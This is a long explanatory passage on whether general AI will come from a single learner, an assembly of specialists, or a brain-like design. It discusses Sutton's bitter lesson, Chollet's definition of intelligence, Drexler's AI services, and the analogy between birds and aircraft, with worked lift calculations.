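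The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, proposes that language combines the outputs of different modules. Suppose one sentence places a toy in the corner to the right of a long wall, and another places it by a blue wall. Grammar allows extra adjectives, so the language system can merge the two into a sentence that places the toy by a long blue wall. The person then "hears" the merged sentence in inner speech. Every module can take it as input, and the cycle repeats.

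Carruthers's proposal resembles the way many AI agents now write messages for other agents to read. But he also held that thinking *must* be modular, because a processor that had to consult everything a person believes would face an unmanageable number of possibilities. He thought neural networks without separate, local representations had succeeded mostly at recognizing patterns. Language models are broadly that kind of network, and they write software and solve difficult mathematical problems, so the argument that only modules could make flexible thinking practical is now much weaker.

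Fodor's argument still gives the single-learner view little support. He thought that computation was always local, and so could not account for reasoning that draws on everything a person knows. That would count against one large program as much as against a thousand small ones. The input problem now supports only a more modest claim, that an assembly needs a way to determine what is relevant across roughly its whole range of tasks. Barrett, Sperber and Carruthers divide this work among the parts, and it is not yet clear how well that works in unfamiliar cases.

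### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The assembly view assumes that general intelligence is a matter of which tasks a system can do. François Chollet, an AI researcher, rejected this in 2019. His definition, which *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes and discusses, identifies intelligence with "skill-acquisition efficiency". A system is intelligent to the extent that it turns a little knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that are new to it. The definition has four main ingredients:

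- *Scope* is the range of tasks under consideration.
- *Priors* are what the system's developers built into it.
- *Experience* is what it has encountered while learning.
- *Generalization difficulty* is how far a task departs from what the priors and experience have prepared the system for.

Chollet states all this in the mathematics of information. Without its weights and averages, the core for a single task is a ratio:

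efficiency = generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Three hypothetical programs end up playing a new card game equally well. In invented units, the first has priors of 10 and experience of 10, and faces a generalization difficulty of 100, so its efficiency is 5. The second has the same priors but needs experience of 990. Even if we generously leave the difficulty at 100, its efficiency is only 0.1. The third needs no practice because its developer has written in the winning strategy. It has nothing to generalize, so its difficulty and efficiency are both 0.

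ARC Prize, an organization that runs tests based on Chollet's ideas, warns that developers with unlimited data or built-in knowledge can "buy" skill, which hides how well a system generalizes by itself. By this standard, the existing skills of a thousand ready-made specialist systems would not count as evidence of generality, and adding another thousand systems would not help.

The definition is open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but questions whether our broad everyday notion of intelligence comes down to that alone. Drexler's example of the expert who can no longer form memories supports this doubt less than it first seems to, because we would be less impressed if the expert merely recited a solution he had learned years ago. In practice, too, someone who needs a set of accounts by Friday has no reason to care whether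 the program learned bookkeeping quickly or came with it installed.

More importantly for the assembly view, Chollet's definition doesn't limit how many parts a system may have. We could measure how efficiently a whole assembly acquires new skills, including any part that builds new specialists. A fixed set of specialists would score badly, but an assembly that could add new ones might do well.

### Whether early success leads anywhere

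Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, argued that success on easy cases need not be the first step along a continuous path to the hard ones. He called the assumption that it is the first-step fallacy, and compared it to climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the Moon. The climber does get closer, but the tree ends, and skill at climbing doesn't help in building a rocket. Much of the appeal of the assembly view comes from the same kind of reasoning about its track record. Engineers have dealt with chess, Go and protein shapes, so people expect them to work through the remaining tasks in the same way.

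In Towards Data Science's *No, you can't get from Narrow AI to AGI*, Peter Voss, who heads an AI company, argues that narrow systems don't lead to general intelligence because they rely directly on their designers' intelligence. Deep Blue's engineers, for example, understood chess well enough to choose sensible features for judging positions. Voss thinks this is still partly true of systems that learn, because people select their data, choose their architecture and tune their settings. If the intelligence in each project comes mainly from the designers, then a hundred successful projects show that the designers are intelligent, and the next project will need them just as much.

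But a bad inference doesn't prove that no path exists. Some early successes did lead to harder ones. TD-Gammon learned backgammon by reinforcement learning and played at the level of the world's best players, and Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo was in a sense a scaled-up version of the same process, with a new way of searching. Dreyfus's objection also applies to single learners, because people who expect one large model to keep improving are also extrapolating from what it has already done.

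In the backgammon example, the method of learning carried over, but the trained player was no use for Go. Deep Blue's chips were even less reusable. Perhaps an early success is a step toward general intelligence when it comes from a method that also works on other problems. Sutton draws roughly this lesson from the whole history of AI.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that over 70 years of research, general methods that make use of more computing power have outperformed methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of a problem. He attributes this to the falling cost of computing. During a single project, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in human knowledge. This is satisfying and helps at first. But computing becomes vastly cheaper over a slightly longer period, and by then the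 built-in knowledge no longer helps and may hinder further improvement. Search and learning are the two kinds of method that can use almost any amount of computing power.

He gives four examples. In chess, programs built to capture human understanding of the game lost to programs that relied on deep search. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, when the winning programs combined search with learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods defeated systems that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Researchers in computer vision once programmed their systems to look for edges and simple solid shapes, and later got much better results from networks that learned what to look for. Researchers found each defeat bitter because they had hoped that methods based on their own understanding would win.

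Sutton also thinks that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down. He argues that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to build in knowledge of space, objects or other agents, and should build in only the methods that let a system discover these things for itself.

The essay compares *methods*, and a general method can produce narrow systems, so it does not prove the single-learner view. Deep Blue, the winner in Sutton's first example, was built only to play chess. Patel made a similar point to Sutton, crediting his friend Toby Ord: MuZero, a later DeepMind program, was, like AlphaZero, a general way of training narrow players. Sutton replied that DeepMind had not been trying to make one agent for all the games. He prefers to think of a person, who lives in one world and meets chess and video games as different situations within it.

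The bitter lesson supports a single learner only if dividing a system into specialists counts as building in human knowledge, since people decide where to separate planning from vision. If Sutton is right about everything else that researchers build in, a system that learns its own division of labor should eventually beat one whose designers chose it. Ngo makes this argument against Drexler, noting that engineers already got better results from "end-to-end" training, in which they train the whole process together and let learning determine what each stage does. He allows that a general intelligence might well have modules, but says people may not be able to specify or even understand them without making the system uncompetitive.

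Ngo also argues that developing a common ability once, in a shared system, will probably be cheaper than developing it separately for each narrow service. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. Services that review contracts, answer complaints and summarize the news, for example, all have to be able to read. Language models largely support this argument, since developers now build very different agents on a single model.

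The economy argument depends on transfer, and Sutton offers the argument surprisingly uncertain support. He told Patel that nothing in today's learning methods itself makes a system generalize well, and that when a system does, it is usually because researchers adjusted things until it did. Patel objected that language models had gone from struggling with simple arithmetic to solving Olympiad problems. Sutton answered that nobody knows enough about what the models had already seen to explain the improvement. He also described his lesson to Patel as "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not apply to the next 70 years.

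### Sutton's doubts about language models

In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton described large language models as both an example of the bitter lesson and a counterexample to it. They seem to fit the lesson because they improve with more computing. However, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he regards them as a "dead end" for superintelligence.

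He has two main objections. First, the models use enormous amounts of computing but get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote. This is a way of building in human knowledge, and he expects it to be surpassed, as earlier ways were, once systems can learn more from their own experience. Second, a model's weights stop changing when its developers release it. It can use what a user writes during a conversation, but it doesn't learn from the conversation the way it did from its training.

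ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* develops the objection about human knowledge. Sutton warned researchers against relying on their own knowledge of a problem, but left a loophole for knowledge that comes in through the training data. A program can generate as many chess games as computing power allows, but somebody has to write every text. A small number of patterns make up most of language, so almost any large sample will cover them. The rare patterns form a long tail that no sample covers fully, and developers can't easily tell which ones are missing. The problem of the incomplete list therefore also arises in the training data of a single learner.

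These objections are weaker against current models than against models that only predict text, because reinforcement learning with checked answers gives current models a goal and a kind of experience. In his interview with Patel, Sutton accepted that a model can have a goal in mathematics, but he thinks the physical world is different because a system there has to learn what its actions lead to. Patel suggested that language models could be the starting point for that kind of learning. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but his practical objection was partly about researchers, who he said get locked into human knowledge when they start from it.

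Learning after release is hard because updating a whole network on a single new example tends to damage what it already knew, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the coding company Cursor avoids this by gathering data from many users and updating its autocomplete model on all of it at once. He counts this as continual learning, but it doesn't let one user teach the model something that only that user needs. Sutton proposes to give every weight its own rate of change. Most weights would hardly move, so old knowledge would stay in place. The network would also keep receiving new units with random weights to learn with.

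These ideas are part of a design that Sutton calls OaK, for "options and knowledge". The agent picks out features of its world and sets itself a sub-problem for each one, much as a baby tries to make a toy repeat a sound. Solving a sub-problem gives the agent an option, which is a way of behaving that reaches a particular result. The agent learns what each option leads to, and these predictions form its model of the world. Sutton told the audience at MIT that he could not yet show any large examples, mainly because reliable continual learning does not exist. So the best-known advocate of the broad learner thinks nobody has built one, and the main example is still the human being. Drexler would point out that people get most difficult things done in organizations.

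### Specialists built on demand

Drexler's development services are meant to fill gaps in the list of specialists by building each one that is missing. If they can do this for any task, a critic can ask whether Drexler has made general intelligence out of narrow parts or whether the services that build the parts must already be generally intelligent.

If the builder is a single broad system, the critic is right, because the generality still comes from that one system. Ngo argues that services will tend to develop in this direction. Once a shared system provides the faculties that many services need, it would be more efficient for that system to learn new tasks as quickly as people do than for people to keep retraining it. At that point, he says, it is no longer a service in Drexler's sense but the kind of AGI that Drexler was offering an alternative to. Ngo thinks much the same about the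 component that combines existing services, because combining them well for new tasks seems to require a broad understanding of the world.

Drexler intended the builder to consist of narrow services too. Ngo expects this reply and says the disagreement would then be about whether such a divided builder could compete with a unified one. In principle, we could locate the generality by removing components. Finding a part whose removal stops everything wouldn't be enough, because removing the power supply would also do that. If one component could handle a wide range of new tasks alone, and the others could handle very few without it, it would be fair to call that component the general intelligence. If no component could do much alone, the generality would belong to the assembly.

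The critic also overlooks a third kind of builder, one that is general but not intelligent. The procedure that trained AlphaZero produced a superb player in each of three games, yet nobody would say the procedure understood any of them. Evolution also produced general minds, though it has no mind itself. With enough computing power, a simple procedure could keep adding specialists for a very long time, and the whole system might eventually do most of what people do.

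A procedure of this kind would be slow. It needs a lot of practice and a clear score for each task, so it would do poorly by Chollet's definition. A hospital can wait a month for a program that reads its new scans, but a nurse facing an angry relative has to decide what to do immediately and won't get a score afterwards.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel argues that this matters for ordinary work because most jobs require many skills specific to one company or situation. AI developers put a lot of effort into training particular skills, such as using a web browser, before release. Patel takes this as a sign that they expect their models to remain poor at learning on the job. He also considers a more favorable explanation, that building a common skill once and sharing it among all copies of a model is cheaper. This makes good sense for web browsing but less for the filing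 habits of one small law firm, where building a specialist might cost more than the work is worth.

Even when the right specialized systems exist, they may not work together. Voss objects that separately built narrow systems are usually incompatible because they use different architectures, algorithms and ways of representing data. He also thinks that developers cannot simply add abilities such as long-term memory or learning from a single example. Agents that communicate in ordinary language avoid part of the incompatibility because they don't need to share any internal design. But a service that reads scans can report a shadow on the left lung without being able to pass on everything that led it to that report, and a second service may need the information left out.

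A single learner could run into a similar difficulty. Sutton imagined a digital mind that sends out copies of itself to study different subjects and then absorbs what they have learned. He warned Patel that this knowledge might corrupt the original or change it into something else.

Voss's objection is strongest for systems that different people built for different purposes. A builder who made all the specialists could give them a common format and teach them to share more than text. That would be quite close to OaK, in which a single learner keeps producing new parts for itself. Drexler would still want people to be able to say what each part is for, but Ngo guesses that the best systems will have parts nobody can describe.

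## The analogy between aircraft and birds

Whether a generally intelligent machine has one part or ten thousand, people can still ask if it has to work the way a brain does. Those who think it doesn't often bring up aircraft. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built a machine that could do it.
2. Aircraft obey the same physical laws as birds, but they have engines and rigid wings instead of muscles and flapping ones.
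3. So a natural example can prove that something is possible without settling how a machine must do it.
4. The human brain is a natural example of general intelligence.
5. So general intelligence is possible, and a machine might achieve it by means quite unlike the brain's.

Philosophers call the idea behind step 3 multiple realizability, which means that different mechanisms can perform the same function. For example, a sundial and a quartz watch both tell the time but have no parts in common.

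In this argument, the brain serves as an existence proof. *The neuroscience of transformers* (2026), a review comparing the brain with the network design behind current language models, uses the term for the narrower claim that large networks of fairly simple units can support flexible thought. That claim goes further than step 4 because it assumes that a living nerve cell is simple in the ways that matter.

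The conclusion in step 5 is only that a machine *might* work differently, because some functions leave designers much less freedom than telling the time does. A key can be brass or steel, but its shape must fit the lock. Facts about flight cannot rule out that general intelligence is more like opening a lock, in which case a machine would need the brain's organization, though not its material.

They do undermine one argument for it, that a feature must be necessary if every known example has it. *Comparative Biologists and Aerospace Engineers* (2026) counts at least four separate origins of powered flight in animals, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, all of which flapped their wings. In 1900, a careful naturalist could have taken this as strong evidence that powered flight requires flapping, but the Wright brothers disproved that three years later with a fixed-wing aircraft. The same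 argument is weaker for human-level intelligence, because we have only one species to generalize from.

### Feathers, pigeons and the Turing test

The neuroscientist David Marr wrote in *Vision* (1982) that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. Someone who knows how wings produce lift can see why feathers have the structure they do, but it is very hard to work out how wings produce lift from the structure of feathers.

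In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford use the comparison to argue about what AI researchers should aim for. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that researchers try to build a machine that could pass as a person in conversation. Hayes and Ford imagine the same test for flight, which a machine would pass if nobody could tell its flying from a bird's. They think inventors pursued roughly this goal for centuries, and had good reason to at first. While nobody knew how birds stayed up, copying as much of the bird as possible, even the beak, was a way of finding out what mattered. But copying birds held inventors back once they understood what a wing was for.

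Hayes and Ford add that programs are often useful because they are *not* like people. They write that making a fast calculator pretend to be slow to seem human would be like "gluing a beak and feathers onto an airplane". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig similarly joke in their standard AI textbook that no book on aeronautics defines the field's aim as building machines so much like pigeons that they fool other pigeons.

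This is an argument against imitating human *behavior*, though, and a machine can imitate behavior without sharing the mechanism that produces it. Language models are pre-trained to imitate human writing on an enormous scale, but their networks are only loosely like brains. Hayes and Ford thought human conversation might always be too subtle for computers, but language models now converse fluently, and they learned to do it largely by imitation.

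More recent writers use the analogy to warn against assuming that machines share the brain's limits. *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a neuron, which needs about a millisecond to reset after it fires. A transistor can switch 800 billion times a second, but someone who had seen only neurons might suppose that every small computing element needs a similar rest. The supplement argues that most facts about birds, such as their light bones, become irrelevant once we know how planes work.

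That is convincing for planes and transistors because engineers understand them in detail. But the supplement also says that nobody knows how current AI models work inside, so it is much harder to tell which facts about brains are irrelevant to them.

### What inventors took from birds

In the popular account, inventors failed to build working aircraft while they copied nature and succeeded once they stopped. Scienceline's *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves* (2017) describes a panel where the physicist Max Tegmark gave this account. He said that the French engineer Clément Ader modeled his flying machines on bats and made little progress, while the Wright brothers built wind tunnels and studied flight itself.

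The part about failure is mostly right. *The Achievement of Flight*, a chapter in a history of NASA's work on aerodynamics, points out that people had the materials for a hang glider thousands of years ago. It attributes much of the delay to the belief that people had to imitate birds to fly. With the naked eye, people could see that a bird's wing flapped, but not exactly what it was doing. In the Middle Ages, a handful of men put on wings of wood, feathers and cloth and jumped to their deaths from towers.

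In 1804 George Cayley, an English country squire, hand-launched a glider no more than a meter long, with a fixed wing, a body and a tail. A bird's wings hold it up, drive it forward and help it steer, and earlier inventors had looked for a single device that would do all three. Cayley separated lift, propulsion and control, so he could test a wing and tail before anyone had built a suitable engine. He later worked on balloons and airships for decades, probably because engines were still too heavy or too weak, but he returned to designing gliders in 1843. One of them carried his coachman across a small valley in 1853. People who want to assemble intelligence from parts could cite Cayley as a precedent, though he had the advantage of knowing which functions he needed.

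The German engineer Otto Lilienthal spent the 1880s measuring how wings generate lift, and from 1891 he made about 2,000 glides. He was willing to imitate nature, as the title of his book, *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*, shows. Hayes and Ford claim that engineers discovered the airfoil, the cross-section that makes a wing work, through experiments with artificial wings and only afterwards recognized it in a gull. This claim is hard to reconcile with Lilienthal's career. His weakness was steering, which he did by swinging his body under the wing. In 1896 a gust tipped his glider's nose up, the wing lost its lift, and he died of injuries from the crash.

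Wilbur and Orville Wright concentrated on control. Wilbur had noticed that birds steer by changing the position of their wings, so the brothers built wings that the pilot could twist. One side then met the air at a steeper angle and rose while the other side dropped. They mastered this in gliders before adding an engine and propellers, which had no model in nature. They began with Lilienthal's figures for lift and later made their own measurements. According to NASA, their experiments gave a value for air pressure on a flat plate very close to the modern one.

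Ader's story doesn't support Tegmark's moral very well either. In 1890 his steam-powered *Éole* rose about twelve inches and covered perhaps 165 feet. It had no tail and no means of sideways control, so it could not have stayed up for long whatever its wings looked like. He might have done better if he had copied birds more closely in these respects. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, was more cautious on the same panel, saying that engineers should take inspiration from biology without just copying it.

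### One equation for both

The analogy works for flight because we can write down the law that birds and aircraft share. For a wing moving through air, the lift is

*L* = ½*ρv*²*SC*

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *v* is the speed of the wing through it, *S* is the area of the wing, and *C* is a number called the lift coefficient. Doubling the area doubles the lift, and doubling the speed quadruples it. As NASA's *Modern Lift Equation Interactive* explains, *C* covers all the complicated effects of the wing's shape and its angle to the air. Engineers usually have to measure it in a wind tunnel.

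We can work out *C* for the Wrights' first powered aircraft. The *1903 Wright Flyer Specifications* give a weight of 605 pounds, plus about 145 for the pilot, and a wing area of 510 square feet. In metric units, that is 340 kilograms and 47.4 square meters. Orville's telegram to his father reported an average speed through the air of 31 miles an hour, or 13.9 meters per second. In level flight the lift has to equal the weight, which is 340 × 9.81, or about 3,340 newtons. With an air density of 1.22 kilograms per cubic meter,

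3,340 = ½ × 1.22 × 13.9² × 47.4 × *C*

so *C* is about 0.6.

The same equation applies to a wandering albatross, which is a good bird to choose because it spends much of its time gliding on outstretched wings. Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, gives a range of 5.9 to 12.7 kilograms for its mass. A bird in the middle of this range weighs about 91 newtons. If we take 0.6 square meters as a round figure for its wing area and assume the same lift coefficient as the Flyer's, it needs a speed of

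*v* = √(91 / (½ × 1.22 × 0.6 × 0.6)) ≈ 20 meters per second

Fernandez reports ground speeds that average 12 meters per second and reach about 24. Ground speed also depends on the wind, so this is only a rough check, but the answer is about the right size. The bird can also fly more slowly by tilting its wings to a steeper angle, which raises *C*.

The albatross has to fly faster than the Flyer because each square meter of its wing carries about twice as much weight. The equation has no term for whether a wing is part of a living animal or made of wood, wire and cloth, which is why we can say that the Wrights kept what mattered when they left out feathers.

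Aircraft designers also kept a lot from birds. An aircraft flies because its wings generate lift, as an albatross's do. A hot-air balloon departs further from birds because it floats instead. Artificial neural networks may be closer to the aircraft than to the balloon, since they borrow from the brain the idea of learning by adjusting the strength of connections. So someone could accept the analogy and still expect a generally intelligent machine to resemble a brain in some important way.

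### The missing theory

Researchers have no agreed theory of intelligence comparable to aerodynamics. Hayes and Ford propose that computer science could provide one. In their version of the analogy, psychologists are like biologists who study birds, AI researchers are like aircraft engineers, and the theory of computation explains what both groups study.

The theory of computation supports multiple realizability to some extent, because very different machines can run the same program. If everything that matters about the brain's work is computation, a computer could in principle do that work. But the theory doesn't identify which programs would be intelligent or provide a way to calculate from a program's design how many kinds of task it could handle. In that respect it is more like Newton's laws of motion, which apply to everything that flies and were over two centuries old when the Wright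 brothers first flew a powered airplane in 1903.

There may never be an equation for intelligence like the one for lift. Banerjee (2025), in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, generally favors the analogy but warns that it may mislead here, because intelligence is much more closely tied to goals, values and contexts than flight is. General intelligence is also a range of abilities that people disagree about how to weigh, whereas lift is a single force measured in newtons.

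Inventors don't always need a finished theory, though. NASA notes that researchers were still discovering the basic principles of aerodynamics when the Wrights designed their first aircraft. The brothers succeeded because they could measure a wing's lift and use the result in their next design. AI researchers also test their models and learn from the results, but they don't have a good way to predict which abilities a new design will have. The lack of a theory is therefore a better reason to doubt predictions about AI than to doubt that someone could build it.

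### Landing in a tree

Rodney Brooks, whose insect-inspired robots came up earlier, hears the comparison with flight almost every week. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II*, he accepts that a machine with human-level intelligence may not need to work much like a person. But he points out that engineers still learn from birds, which is why many jets now have small upturned wingtips. He also thinks people exaggerate how thoroughly engineers have mastered flight. Nobody can take off from the ground and perch in a tall tree, as a bird can, and aircraft that can land almost anywhere are large and very noisy.

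It is hard to say whether birds or aircraft are better, even in respects that can be measured. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with ten machines on two measures. The first is how far a flier can travel on a given amount of energy. The second multiplies this distance by the flier's mass, so a heavier flier scores higher for travelling the same distance on the same energy.

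| Flier | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m per joule) | Distance per energy (meters per kilojoule) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| 1903 Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

The butterfly is far ahead on distance, mainly because it weighs about half a gram. When mass is also counted, the Zephyr, a very light solar-powered aircraft, does about 50 times better than the albatross. But the comparison leaves out the energy the Zephyr gets from the sun and the albatross gets from the wind. In an earlier version of the page, which didn't include the Zephyr, AI Impacts found the albatross two to eight times better than the best machine. Adding one aircraft reversed the result, so it would be unwise to conclude much from either ranking.

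In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador uses the limits of aircraft to argue for brain-like machines. A plane is faster than a bird and carries more, he writes, but it cannot dive into water for a fish or swoop silently on a mouse. He thinks "general" intelligence is a very specialized set of human abilities, and argues that a machine would need a structure similar to the brain's to match them closely.

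Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, add that aircraft engineers are not trying to reach "bird-level" flight, whereas many AI researchers are trying to reach human-level intelligence. This is a serious problem for the analogy. Engineers could choose the parts of flying that suited them, such as carrying heavy loads in straight lines between runways, and ignore perching. Researchers trying to build AGI can't be selective in this way, because AGI is usually defined as AI that can do nearly every cognitive task a person can.

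In the satire *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs*, Guzey mocks this kind of objection by pointing out that no plane can match a hummingbird's stability in violent winds. Planes became enormously useful anyway, and AI could too, but a system can be useful without being general.

Zador's conclusion still goes further than his evidence. The fact that planes can't catch mice doesn't show that only something built like an owl could, and few engineers have had a reason to try. Since he wrote, language models have learned to do much of the "specialized set" he had in mind, including programming and mathematics, although their structure differs from the brain's in many ways. Brooks suggests a harder test, a robot that looks after an old man in his own home for years. It would have to lift him safely out of bed, notice if his pajamas were wet, and still understand him when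 he began to lose his words. This may be AI's closest equivalent to a bird landing in a tree, though part of the difficulty is physical rather than cognitive.

### Wings and the Moon

People who favor the analogy also remind Brooks that the physicist Lord Kelvin dismissed heavier-than-air flight less than a decade before the Wrights succeeded. Brooks answers that Kelvin's generation lacked one main thing, an understanding of control, while AI researchers lack "at least a hundred such things", though he doesn't show how he arrived at that number.

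In 2020 Brooks offered a version of the analogy that favors the skeptics. He compared AI research since 1956 to flight, first in balloons and kites and then in better machines, and human-level intelligence to the Moon. No improvement to a winged aircraft will get it to the Moon, because lift is proportional to the air density *ρ* in the lift equation. In space *ρ* is practically zero, so the lift is too, however large or fast the wing. Similarly, Dreyfus's tree climber gets closer to the Moon but cannot reach it by climbing.

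An engineer can calculate that wings will fail in space because we know how air thins with height. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI, so the comparison illustrates Brooks's pessimism but does little to support it. Brooks admits that he held the belief first and then looked for an analogy to fit it.

The comparison does not support the brain-based view either. People reached the Moon in rockets, which are even less like birds than aircraft are. If Brooks is right, AI researchers need a new method, which might resemble the brain less than the current one does.

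### Why a complicated brain proves little

AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave the analogy its most careful defense in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (January 2021), a reply to people who list things that brains have and AI lacks. He imagines a similar argument in the late 1800s. An optimist predicts flying machines within a few years of engines matching the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. A skeptic objects that birds flap and can repair themselves, and that nobody knows how they soar for so long or steer without crashing. The optimist is right even though much of what the skeptic says is true.

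Kokotajlo's explanation is that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even when a simple, wasteful one would work. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and make birth far more dangerous, so evolution favored clever shortcuts instead. A longer childhood would give an animal more time to learn but also more chances to be eaten, so evolution favored built-in instincts. Engineers who can get more computing power and data don't face the same pressures.

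His point is easy to express in terms of probability. Let *E* be the fact that the brain is complicated and hard to understand. Bayes' rule tells us how *E* should change the odds that a simple design could be generally intelligent:

odds after *E* = odds before × P(*E* if a simple design works) / P(*E* if none does)

Suppose a simple design is as likely to work as not. If a complicated brain is certain when no simple design works, and 95 percent likely when one does, then *E* changes the odds to 0.95 to 1. The probability that a simple design works drops only from 50 percent to about 49. These numbers are invented, but Kokotajlo's point is that a complicated brain is nearly as likely in one case as in the other, so *E* is almost no evidence either way.

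Kokotajlo says a better objection would have to show that AI needs some particular feature of the brain, and that researchers won't work out how to supply it soon after they have large enough networks and enough training. His example is learning from little data, which people do much better than AI systems. Someone could argue that larger networks won't close this gap, and that running a company requires the ability because a slow learner would make expensive mistakes and the world would change before it caught up. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument, though he isn't yet convinced that its claims are true. Sutton's complaint that language models stop learning after release could be developed in the same way.

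Kokotajlo also makes the bolder claim that engine power largely determined when people learned to fly. He guessed this first, then had an assistant collect engine data, which showed that powered flight arrived at about the time engines caught up with bird muscle. On this account, insight and experiment decided who flew first, but not the decade in which it happened. He suggests that network size and training time could play the same role in AI as engine power did in flight.

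The history of flight gives this claim only partial support. In 1894 the inventor Hiram Maxim tested a biplane that weighed nearly four tons and had two 180-horsepower steam engines. Each horsepower had to lift at most about 25 pounds, compared with more than 60 for the Wrights' 12-horsepower Flyer. Maxim's machine rose a few inches and crashed into its guide rail, because its structure was weak and its controls didn't work. Kokotajlo could answer that he says more power makes it easier to *find* a good design, not that it can rescue a bad one. The Wrights found a good design nine years later.

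But nobody could have learned from Maxim's engines whether his aircraft would fly. Kokotajlo himself calls flight weak evidence about AI. He would like someone to study many inventions that had an obvious model in nature, since flight might be unusual.

The men who jumped from towers with feathers on their arms, Maxim, and the Wrights, who used a wind tunnel, had all seen birds fly. They were all right that flight was possible, but seeing birds didn't show them which method would work. Similarly, someone training a larger language model and someone connecting thousands of specialist systems can both cite the human brain as evidence that general intelligence is possible, but its existence doesn't show which approach will work.

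## The case that general intelligence needs the brain's design

Kokotajlo asked anyone who doubts the comparison with aircraft to name a particular feature of the brain that AI needs and that researchers won't soon know how to supply. People who hold the brain-based view have named several, including an early grasp of objects and causes, the ability to learn from little data, learning that continues through life, and a body. Each of these requires an argument with two steps:

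1. A generally intelligent system must have a certain ability.
2. Only a mechanism like the brain's can provide that ability.

The first step is usually easier to defend. For example, a machine that never learned anything new would soon fail at jobs that people learn as they do them. But machines have to resemble brains only if the second step is also true, and how plausible that is depends on how close a resemblance people have in mind.

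### Anatomy, algorithms and functions

A rat can find its way home across a field it has explored. To build a machine that does the same, an engineer could copy the rat's anatomy, reproducing its brain cell by cell. The engineer could instead copy the rat's algorithm by giving the machine an internal map with units that become active at particular places, as some cells in a rat's brain do. A third option is to copy only the function, for example by using a satellite receiver to navigate.

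To emulate a whole brain, researchers would preserve it, cut it into thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes, trace every cell and connection, and simulate the network on a computer. A faithful enough copy should work even if nobody had a theory of intelligence. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 nerve cells in 1986 and that of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000, in 2024. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as how each connection changes with experience. Even a perfect emulation would show only that the brain's design is enough for general intelligence, not that a machine needs it.

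Cognitive architectures copy the mind's algorithms instead. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began building Soar, one of the best known, in the early 1980s. Its working memory holds a description of the current situation, and if-then rules use that description to propose what to do next. If a robot running Soar comes to two doors and no rule favors either, Soar treats this as an impasse and creates a smaller problem of choosing a door, which it might solve by simulating what lies behind each. It then stores the result as a new rule so it can choose immediately next time.

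In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere described the features that several such systems shared, which researchers now call the common model of cognition. The model has a working memory, separate long-term memories for facts and skills, and components for perception and movement. An AI agent built on a language model has rough equivalents of most of these. Its current input serves as working memory, its files can hold facts, and its weights contain its skills. They are alike mainly in function, though, since a network with billions of weights works very differently from a list of if-then rules.

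Few prominent supporters of the brain-based view think that machines must copy the brain's anatomy. Writing in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Zador describes the history of AI as "borrowing ideas from neuroscience, squinting, and translating them into algorithms". In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues want to combine neural networks with more structured models of the mind. Both claims are about algorithms and functions rather than anatomy.

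Claims about function are the easiest to defend but the least informative. If a machine counts as brain-like whenever it performs a brain's functions, by any means, then the satellite receiver is rat-like, and the brain-based view no longer conflicts with the different-mechanism view.

### Objects, causes and plans

At a time when the most successful networks mainly recognized patterns, Lake and colleagues argued that machines would need causal models of the world to explain things as well as label them. A network might correctly label a photograph "cups", but a toddler who sees a tower of cups wobble can tell that it is about to fall and will pull her hand away. Lake and colleagues wanted to ground such models in simple theories of physics and psychology. They also wanted machines to combine old ideas into new ones, and to get better at learning as they learned.

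Experiments with babies are part of the case that some of this knowledge must be built in. Within months of birth, babies look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, as if they had expected something else. Some psychologists conclude that children are born with "core knowledge" of objects, or at least with a strong tendency to acquire it. A learner that started with either could ignore many explanations that a network without them would have to rule out.

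LeCun set out a related proposal in 2022, with more emphasis on planning. He thinks a machine should learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what the machine's own actions would change. Predicting every pixel of a video would waste computation on flickering shadows and moving leaves, so LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts an abstract summary of the scene instead. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the central idea is that this may use a model's capacity better than reconstructing every texture and shadow.

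A robot arm can use such a model to put a cup on a shelf:

1. An encoder turns the camera's view into a list of numbers, *s*, and a picture of the cup on the shelf into another list, *g*.
2. A predictor takes *s* and a possible movement and estimates what the list would be afterwards.
3. A planning program tries many sequences of movements in the predictor and picks the one whose final list is closest to *g*.
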